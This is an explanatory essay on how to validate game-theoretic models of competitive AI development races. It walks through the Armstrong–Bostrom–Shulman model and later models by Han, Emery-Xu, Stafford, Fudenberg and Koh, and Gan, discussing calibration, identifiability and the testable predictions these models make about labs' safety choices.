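# Validating AI race models without historical instances of the race

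## What AI race models are and why they are hard to check

AI race models are formal models of how companies or states trade speed against safety when they compete to build advanced AI and being first brings an advantage. Most come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. As in an arms race, every side would prefer that all sides take care, yet each has a reason to take slightly less care than its rival. Researchers can use a model to calculate, for example, the probability of a disaster with five competitors instead of two. It is hard to know whether to believe the result, because no such race has yet finished.

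### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is one of the earliest and simplest examples. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be powerful enough to transform society. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

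The winner gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams do not mind who wins when e = 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who extended the model, explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that e = 0.4 means a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

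Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ:

s = Δ/e if Δ is smaller than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

The rule comes from the follower's incentive to overtake the leader. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher s, the follower would do better by undercutting it.

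Suppose the leader has capability 0.8, the follower has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses safety 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The follower can match that score only by dropping its safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by cutting its safety. The leader therefore builds the AI with a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80%, and a lead of 0.5 or more removes it.

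That example covers one pair of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for the average chance of disaster when the teams' capabilities are assigned at random, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to four cases. A higher µ means that skill matters more in the race and risk-taking matters less.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
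|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and so does having more teams in most situations. The three researchers were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. It is less clear whether private or public knowledge is safer, because teams that reveal their capabilities to each other lower the risk from 56% to 42% in the first row but raise it from 33% to 42% in the last. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which the answer also depends on how decisive a small lead is. The algebra can't show which row describes the companies now building AI.

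### Decisions that turn on race reasoning

Armstrong and colleagues thought their model might help plan and regulate AI development. They suggested building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards methods where skimping on safety adds little speed. Others have since used the model to design policies. Bova and colleagues used it to study an agreement under which firms promise in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge shrinks the gap between winning and losing, which in the model amounts to lower enmity. If firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profit, effective enmity in the worked case falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader's safety doubles to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%.

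Governments are another intended audience. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is for policymakers who must choose between accelerating and cooperating on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies game theory to the United States and China. Both papers were produced for the research organisation RAND. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulating a race does good, and finds conditions under which it does harm.

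Much of the current debate uses no equations but relies on the same reasoning as the formal models. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability of the day). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, with companies in democratic countries coordinating on limits and governments then seeking agreement with their rivals. Information sharing raises the same issues. Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR access to internal evidence on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

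Export controls illustrate the model's dependence on unmeasured quantities. Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on Chinese labs' access to advanced computing power, partly to avoid a "neck-and-neck race" by 2028. In the worked case, such controls widen the lead, Δ. If Δ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity, e, stays at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the controls also embitter the rival and its enmity matters as much as the leader's, so that e rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for both, safety stays at 0.4 despite the larger lead. To use the model for this decision, a reader needs to know how export controls affect enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues offer no way to find out.

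Race models also reach different conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests in its subtitle that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Both claims may follow from their assumptions, so a government deciding whether to negotiate has to judge which assumptions are closer to the truth.

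### Parameters, calibration, validation and identification

A parameter is a number that somebody must set before a model gives results. The parameters in the Armstrong model are the number of teams, the enmity e and the maximum capability µ. Calibration means setting parameters so that the model's output matches chosen data or judgments. Suppose an analyst judges that the leading lab is 0.2 ahead and takes 40% of full precautions. Solving 0.4 = 0.2/e gives e = 0.5. The model now reproduces the 40% only because the analyst chose e to match it.

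Validation means testing whether a model is good enough for a stated use, on evidence that was not used to build it. With e fixed at 0.5, the model implies that if the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's precautions will fall to 20%. If the lead then does shrink to 0.1, an analyst can measure the precautions and see whether the prediction was wrong.

The US Department of Defense (2024), which relies on simulations for many of its decisions, distinguishes verification from validation in its instruction *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*. Verification establishes that a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation establishes how far the model is "an accurate representation of the real world" for a specific intended use. The department adds accreditation, an official decision that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose.

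The Armstrong model is easy to verify. If a computer draws a million pairs of capabilities and applies the rule s = Δ/e to each pair, the average chance of disaster will come to the 42% in the table's first row. This confirms an integral, but it doesn't show whether any company has ever set its safety budget by its lead over the next competitor. Clean algebra can make a model's assumptions about behavior seem better supported than they are.

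Whether a model is valid also depends on its intended use. A model might be good enough to show that competition can reduce safety, which requires only a plausible mechanism, and still be useless for estimating the chance of disaster in a particular year. Anyone who cites a race model should therefore say what it is being used for, so that others can judge whether it is valid for that purpose.

Identification concerns whether the available data can distinguish one parameter value or model from another. The leader's rule depends only on the ratio of the lead Δ to the enmity e, so a lead of 0.2 with enmity 0.5 gives the same safety level, 0.4, as a lead of 0.1 with enmity 0.25. An observer who sees only the leader's precautions cannot separate the two cases, however long the observation lasts. Yet the forecasts differ if the lead grows by 0.1. Safety rises to 0.6 in the first case, leaving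 a 40% chance of disaster, and to 0.8 in the second, leaving a 20% chance.

Measuring the lead directly would help, but it is difficult because the model expresses capability in units of safety given up. The score is c − s, so a follower could erase a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of full precautions. A ten-point gap on a test of programming skill is not in those units, and someone has to supply a conversion rate between test points and safety.

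### Why direct validation is impossible

Modelers ordinarily validate a model of rare harms by comparing its predictions with what happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper on models of AI harm in general, contrasts flood models, which actuaries can check against flood records, with AI risk models, which describe catastrophes that have not occurred. It points out that waiting for those catastrophes would defeat the purpose of having the models. AGI has not arrived either, so no forecaster has a track record on its arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has independently stress-tested the models that most influence expectations.

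No race to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as thoroughly as industrialisation did, has reached its end. Researchers therefore cannot look up what precautions the winner took or compare the outcome with the 60% in the worked case. Han and colleagues give the lack of accessible data on the race as a reason for building a model at all. That is a fair reason, but the same lack means that neither their model nor any other race model can be tested in the ordinary way.

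The outcome of most interest may also happen only once, or never. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI is a one-time event, and the game ends when it arrives. A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose an analyst considers two models equally credible, one giving a 60% chance of disaster and the other 20%. If the race ends safely, the analyst should still give the first model a one-in-three chance of being the better one. If it ends in disaster, that chance rises to three in four, but by then the answer may be useless. An analyst could learn more from the fuller record of leads and precautions that a finished race would leave, but that record would also come after the decisions it was meant to inform.

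Researchers can now observe at best an early part of the race. Labs overtake one another with each new release, and no release has settled the competition. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing legal speed limits on AI's improvement of itself and cooperation with China on safety, which would make little sense if the race were over. The later part of the race may also work differently from the earlier part. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If a leading lab can use its AI to extend its lead in this way, several years in which followers kept catching up would be a poor guide to how the race ends. Some philosophers of science go further and deny that anyone can strictly validate a model of an open system, one exposed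 to influences from outside the model.

Analysts have only indirect evidence for checking a race model. They can test parts of it against earlier technology races, the conduct of frontier labs since 2022, and experiments in which people or language models play out a simulated race with something at stake. They can also run the model on past data to see whether it predicts what happened next, or publish its forecasts of nearer events and score them once the outcomes are known.

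## Turning a race model's claims into testable predictions

The first step in validating a race model is to write down the decision that someone wants to base on it. The second is to find the result the decision depends on, since a model may contain a dozen results, of which only one or two matter for a given decision. The third is to work out what labs or governments would be doing today if that result holds.

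A regulator deciding whether to make frontier labs disclose the capabilities of unreleased models needs to know how labs respond to learning how far along their rivals are. If that knowledge makes labs less inclined to rush, labs that know a lot about each other should spend more time on safety than labs that know little, and an analyst could look for that difference. Evidence on disclosure won't help a regulator weighing a merger between two labs, who needs a result about the number of competitors.

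### Imitation and the length of the race

Han and colleagues model developers who tend to copy whichever behavior earns the most. Two developers race through W rounds of work. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it is unsafe in every round, it has probability p of losing everything it has earned. Each round brings a small income, and finishing first brings a large prize, B, which the two share if they finish together.

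When the prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, two safe developers each earn B/2W per round. Two unsafe developers each earn s(1 − p) times as much, where 1 − p is their chance of avoiding disaster. The two pairs do equally well when p = 1 − 1/s, and above that value everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so imitation favors safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

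For developers who gain 50% in speed by cutting corners, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe behavior spreads although all developers would gain from safety. Below 33%, the average developer does better in an unsafe population, so forcing everyone to be safe would reduce welfare. Above 78%, safety spreads without regulation. Adding developers raises the upper threshold, because a single corner-cutter can win the race.

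When the prize is remote, the problem is reversed, and developers in the middle zone are safe even though they would collectively earn more by taking risks. A regulator using this model therefore has to know whether the prize is near, as well as p and s.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the Armstrong model but let luck affect who wins. If one state's performance exceeds its rival's by d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). Here e is the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1, 77% when m = 6 and 98% when m = 20. As m approaches infinity, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the Armstrong model.

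If each state knows only its own capability, weaker states take less care. A strong state will probably win even if it takes precautions, while a weak one has to take risks to have a chance. If both capabilities are public, the gap between them matters more. States cut safety sharply when the gap is small and compete less when it is large.

Which effect is larger depends on m. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. A regulator deciding on disclosure therefore needs to know which side of the threshold m falls on, but nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues do name one observable implication, which is that early in development, when progress is very uncertain, states should put safe development ahead of winning.

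### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds time to the race. Two states each have a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise by one in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Below level 3, the most powerful version causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and a version one level down causes one with a smaller probability, δ₁. At level 3 the technology is safe. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster.

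A laggard at level 1 has only one version to deploy, and it is a risky one. Its choice depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying this basic version ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster. Under the conditions of their main theorem:

- If the product is above a threshold, the laggard deploys, and a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie.
- If it is below the threshold but above 2δ₁, the laggard waits, and a tie is more dangerous.
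- If it is 2δ₁ or less, nobody deploys until the technology is safe.

For instance, if δ₁ is 1%, enmity of 0.2 multiplied by a 10% chance of ending the race gives 0.02, just low enough for everyone to wait. More enmity or a more effective basic version ends the waiting.

The draft also warns safety researchers that a small safety advance can raise the overall chance of disaster. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of disaster is below about 17%, but a laggard can hold back if the chance is just above 17%. An advance that moves the figure from slightly above 17% to slightly below it therefore raises the overall risk, because the laggard no longer holds back. An analyst could look for this behavior by checking whether labs deploy more boldly after a partial improvement in safety methods.

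### The number of firms and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom if it arrives.

In the model, the expected value of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative above a critical number of firms, but firms still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

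The critical number of firms matters for policies that restrict computing power. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the chance of doom changes sign at that number. With few firms, extra resources can lower the chance of doom by leaving room for more safety work, so restricting computing power could raise it. Firms are easy to count, but to locate the critical number, an analyst would also need to know what AGI is worth to each firm and how badly it would fare in a catastrophe.

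### Stopping and pacing

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop for good. Development creates a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The hazard disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race has a ceiling at the point where the proportional gain in profit from continuing, with the rival stopped at the same level, no longer exceeds the hazard. For example, if another year of work would add about 8% to a firm's profits, the ceiling is where the hazard reaches 8% a year. A firm can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and would gain nothing by continuing alone. The frontier also advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

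This restraint can fail if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival unknowingly keeps racing, and if detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing. If trust is low, meaning each firm thinks its rival would probably never stop, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Faster detection can hurt at this level, because it makes waiting for the rival to stop first more attractive. Once detection is fast enough, early stopping becomes possible again.

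In a later model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, and firms' top development speed is 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing means that tied firms at the safety limit advance together at speed g. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own development and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

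The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety limit worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard. There are three regions:

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The cutoffs compare the hazard with the profit growth forgone by pacing. One of the paper's examples, rescaled to yearly rates, has α at 20%, β at 10%, g at one half and a discount rate of 30%. Profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster if both firms race than if both pace, so pacing cannot last if the hazard is below 5%. If the rival races regardless, a firm that slows down gives up 10 points of growth a year, so racing can last until the hazard reaches 10%. Between 5% and 10%, each firm's best choice depends on what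 it expects the other to do. Even above 10%, pacing isn't guaranteed from every starting point, because a leader far beyond the safety limit may prefer to keep racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle region, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a lead before its rival responds. Under the paper's formula, with the yearly rates above and a constant hazard of 6%, pacing lasts only if rivals learn of internal progress within about ten months. At 9%, the delay can be about six years. Disclosure would make no difference below 5%, where firms race anyway, or above 10%, where pacing can survive any delay. A regulator relying on this model to justify disclosure requirements would have to argue that the hazard is in the middle region.

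### Where the predictions conflict

Two further models address how states respond to danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states can only pause or race. If both think the cost of losing control is high enough, both pause. At some lower perceived costs, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are accelerating investment while acknowledging a potential catastrophe, and models the race as each side trying to preempt the other.

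The table sets out the main predictions. Its last column marks whether the models disagree.

| Question | Yes | Another answer | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a trailing actor take more risk? | Emery-Xu and colleagues, if capabilities are private; Stafford and colleagues, if enmity is high and the laggard is capable | Emery-Xu and colleagues: less competition if a wide gap is public; *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*: it races, but only the leader's position creates risk | Yes |
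| Do more rivals raise risk? | Han and colleagues, if the prize is near; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No clear opposing result | Little |
| Does knowing a rival's position help? | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, at intermediate hazard; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if decisiveness is low | Emery-Xu and colleagues: harmful if decisiveness is high; *Racing to Ruin*: faster news of a stop can hurt if trust is intermediate | Yes |
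| Does higher perceived danger slow everyone? | Han and colleagues and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, above their upper thresholds | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: firms may race at a negative expected value; *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*: the laggard may race alone | Yes |
| Do rivals slow down if one firm does? | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if the commitment is credible | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*: a follower races until it catches up | Yes |

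A question can help an analyst choose between models only if the models make different predictions about it. If two models both give an observation an 80% chance, seeing it doesn't change their relative credibility.

The prediction in the second row is therefore the least useful, although it may be the best-known claim about AI races. Evidence that labs spend a smaller share on safety as their number grows would support the general idea that competition makes labs less cautious, but it would hardly help anyone choose between Han and colleagues' model of imitators and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of firms.

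The first row is more promising if the analyst picks a laggard that knows it is well behind, is hostile to the leader and has a technology good enough to deploy. Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a wide, public gap will lead such a laggard to compete less, while Stafford and colleagues' suggests that it will gamble. A laggard that is only slightly behind, or that can't see the leader, would be a poorer test.

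The last row offers perhaps the clearest test. If a leading lab credibly commits to slower development, its rivals should also slow down under one model, but under the other they should keep up their pace until they catch up with the leader. We should be able to observe the difference before any rival catches up.

### What can be observed, and when

Each prediction about risk covers both conduct and disasters. Analysts can observe some of the conduct now and some only after the race changes. They can't observe the probability of disaster before the outcome.

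| Prediction | Observable now | Observable only later | Never observable before the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing actors take more risk | Testing time and safety spending of leaders and laggards | Whether a lab changes its conduct after catching up | Whether the difference changed the chance of disaster |
| More rivals raise risk | The number of labs and what they disclose about spending | Spending after a merger or a new entry | The chance of doom with five labs instead of two |
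| Knowing a rival's position helps | Conduct where labs already know more or less about each other | Conduct before and after a disclosure rule | Whether disclosure prevented a disaster |
| Higher perceived danger slows everyone | Stated concern and pace of development | Conduct after a frightening incident | The true hazard, and so the region the race is in |
| Rivals slow down if one firm does | Responses to any slowdown that has already happened | Responses to a new, credible commitment | Whether restraint would last to the end of the race |

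In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, having more firms raises the share of spending that goes to speed, which makes the technology arrive sooner and increases the chance of doom. An analyst could check the first step with good accounts from the labs. The last step also depends on how much safety a given amount of spending buys, which the analyst can't learn by comparing budgets. A regulator could therefore have strong evidence that mergers raise safety spending and still not know by how many percentage points a merger reduces the risk.

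Some predictions are hard to refute even when the labs' conduct is visible. Racing is consistent with two of the three hazard regions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Fudenberg and Koh find that endless racing is possible when detection is slow, but on any given day it looks the same as a race that will stop next year.

Public statements are easier to collect than budgets, but they are less useful for telling models apart. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." That answer fits *Racing to Ruin*, where firms may want to stop only if their rivals do. It also fits Han and colleagues' dilemma zone, and Bueno de Mesquita's point that firms may support common rules because the rules would ease the pressure on them. An analyst would learn more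 from what Google DeepMind did after a competitor had paused.

### How vague definitions protect a model

All of these tests need a measure of caution, but caution means different things in different models. Armstrong and colleagues equate it with the winner's chance of avoiding disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' draft, it means deploying an older version or waiting. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat it as a use of resources. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no safety spending, because safety knowledge advances by itself and firms choose only their speed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, safety is either 1, for a pause, or 0.85, for racing, which stands for a 15% risk of catastrophe.

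Suppose a lab falls behind and then expands its safety team from 50 people to 80, while its total research staff grows from 500 to 1,000. Its safety headcount has risen by 60%, but the safety team's share of staff has fallen from 10% to 8%. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing these figures can use the share to argue that laggards take more risk or the headcount to argue the opposite, so the result doesn't test either claim.

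The historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper show how easily evidence of risk can differ from the quantity in the model. They sort four episodes by the size of the gap and by whether capabilities were public, and label the risk in each as high or low. The evidence of high risk is a rapid American buildup in the missile race of the 1950s and 1960s, and the renewed priority Eisenhower gave to a satellite project in the space race. For South Africa's secret nuclear program, the evidence of low risk includes the absence of a race with its rivals. These may all be related to danger, but none of them measures the model's s, the share of performance given up for safety.

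Unmeasured parameters also let a model's defender avoid refutation. If disclosure is followed by more caution, the defender can say that decisiveness was low, and if it is followed by less, that decisiveness was high. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and they infer it from how certain the people involved said they were about progress. That is a reasonable start, but researchers have to infer it before anyone looks at safety. Stafford and colleagues' model has the same problem with enmity, because either a gap or a tie can be more dangerous depending on the level of enmity.

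By defining a race model's terms in advance, an analyst can prevent defenders from redefining them after a prediction fails. To test the claim that trailing labs take more risk, the analyst could measure safety effort as the number of days outside evaluators have to test a model before its release. A lab would count as trailing if its previous model scored below the best competing model on a named capability index. The prediction would fail if, over the next twenty major releases, trailing labs gave evaluators at least as many days as leading labs. Defenders of the race model can object that days of outside testing are a poor measure of caution, but they should do so before the first of those releases.

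## Separating what a model was fitted to from what it predicts

A clearly defined prediction is no evidence for a model if the modeler used the answer to set the parameters. Before crediting a race model with a success, an analyst should list its inputs and sort them into four kinds:

- Measured numbers come from observation, and somebody else could check them.
- Expert judgments are estimates by people with relevant knowledge.
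- Assumed numbers are the modeler's own choices, often round ones.
- Fitted numbers are the values that make the model's output match a target.

A fitted parameter is only as reliable as the value it was fitted to. If a modeler solves for a parameter that makes the model reproduce a guess, the parameter is also a guess, even if it is reported to several decimal places.

### Auditing a model of three labs

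*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists the status of every input, which makes it unusually easy to audit. Its model covers takeoff, the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each devote a constant share of their computing power to capability research. More research gets a lab to the end of takeoff sooner but leaves less time to build the safety knowledge that lowers the hazard of catastrophe. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity.

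A lab's willingness to slow down depends on how much an extra month would reduce cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. Gan calls this reduction the value of a month, V. When no lab can gain by changing its research share,

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end. The first term is Nr instead of r because each lab counts only 1/N of the hazard its speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The second term is the reward for getting ahead of rivals. A rule that set the same research share for every lab would slow them until V = r.

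With Gan's baseline numbers, the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% a month and the second is 7.5%. They add up to about 8.3%, so racing labs slow down only if a month of delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least that much. These labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would put 0.06% of their compute into capability research, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

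The table sorts the main inputs.

| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | Judgment, moved to a new setting |
| Number of labs | 3 | Judgment |
| Research and safety shares of compute | 50% and 5% | Assumed |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
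| Research speed at the end, for the same compute | 10 times the start | Assumed |
| Share of hazard in the second half of capability growth | 75% | Assumed |
| Prize share, π | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate, r | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Rate at which safety research adds knowledge | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Scale of the hazard | 0.38 | Fitted to the 75% |
| Contest sensitivity, κ | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

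None of these is a measurement. The judgments come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group described itself as highly uncertain and gave the figures "for the sake of example", as what imaginary risk assessors might conclude, so they hardly count even as expert judgment. Gan also changes what the 40% refers to. The AI Futures Project gave it for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, while Gan applies it to a year's pause at the start of the takeoff.

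Measurements exist for two of the assumed inputs, the share of compute spending that goes to research and the growth rate of compute. In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan reports that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving its models, which makes the research share about 60%. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, a doubling every six months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

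Gan's 50% and six months therefore describe recent labs reasonably well. But all these figures predate the model's takeoff period, and labs may behave differently once it starts.

### Which outputs could have come out wrong

Gan chose κ to make racing labs in the model put 50% of their compute into research, so the model's 50% result does not test the model. The same is true of the 18-month and 75% figures.

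A less obvious case is the finding that the contest accounts for about 94% of the difference between what racing labs and a common rule require from a month of delay. The difference is 8.25% − 0.25% = 8 percentage points, of which the contest accounts for 7.5. But once Gan has set V, N and r, the contest must account for whatever remains. Gan acknowledges that changing the prize share and refitting κ cannot test this result, because doing so always gives 94%.

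The 50% target also fixes only the product of κ and π. An analyst could choose any of these pairs:

| Prize share, π | Contest sensitivity, κ | Effect of a one-year head start on a lab's odds against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.15 | Multiplied by 6 |
| 50% | 0.075 | Multiplied by 2.5 |
| 75% | 0.05 | Multiplied by 1.8 |

All three match the research share equally well, but they give different predictions for what happens if one lab slows down slightly. With three labs, rivals also slow down if π is above one half and speed up if it is below. Gan assumes π is exactly one half, at which rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether rivals would follow a lab that slows down, because the answer depends on a round number that Gan picked.

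Gan did not use the model's other outputs in the fitting, so they could be wrong. With κ and the prize held fixed, the model predicts that two labs would put only 11% of their compute into research, while four would put in 95%, the most it allows. If one of three labs cut its research share to 0.06%, the others would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. Someone could in principle check these predictions about labs' conduct.

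They are fragile, though. Raising κ by 9% increases the racing labs' research share from 50% to 75%, and lowering it by 19% reduces the share to 25%. A defender of the model could therefore fit almost any observed share by adjusting κ slightly. The effect of adding labs also depends on an assumption about hazard. Gan's baseline divides a fixed hazard among the labs, but if each new lab adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as labs join.

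### The same behavior under different dangers

Gan also fits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing labs again choose 50% research and finish in 18 months, so an observer who saw only their behavior could not tell the two cases apart.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Research share of racing labs | 50% | 50% |
| Value of a month at that share | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest sensitivity, κ | 0.075 | About 0.01 |
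| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest before the externality | 91% | 69% |
| Part closed by removing the contest after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the first case, labs race despite a large danger because a head start is worth a lot. In the second, the danger is smaller, so a weak contest produces the same speed, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.1. For the 25% case, Gan's formula gives a product κπ of (1.7% − 0.75%)/2, or about 0.5% a month. Dividing this by a prize share of one half gives a κ of about 1% a month.

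The last three rows concern the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, which is 69 percentage points in the first case. Removing the contest but leaving the hazard externality in place lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Neither order is more correct, so Gan averages the results from both.

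On average, the contest is the larger cause in the 75% case and the smaller one in the 25% case. This difference might affect whether a government chooses to shrink the prize for winning or to make labs answerable for shared harm, but watching the labs' research shares would not help it decide.

Better data on the contest would help somewhat. If an analyst knew κ and π from independent evidence, the formula would give V, which would indicate something about the danger. But unlike the labs in Gan's model, which know the true hazard, real labs have only beliefs about it. Even a perfect reading of their conduct would reveal only how dangerous they think the race is, and they could all be wrong.

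### Where no fit exists

The calibration fails for some combinations of inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes racing labs choose 50% research. At a 10% chance, for example, the value of a month at that share is 0.63%. Discounting and the hazard externality already total 0.75%, which is enough to push labs past 50% without any contest, so the prize would have to favor latecomers to hold them at 50%.

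A takeoff shorter than about 13 months causes a different problem, because the same 75% danger is concentrated in less time. Each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous, so slowing down adds more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at 16% research and then falls. A lab whose rivals choose 50% would do better by almost stopping or by racing at the maximum.

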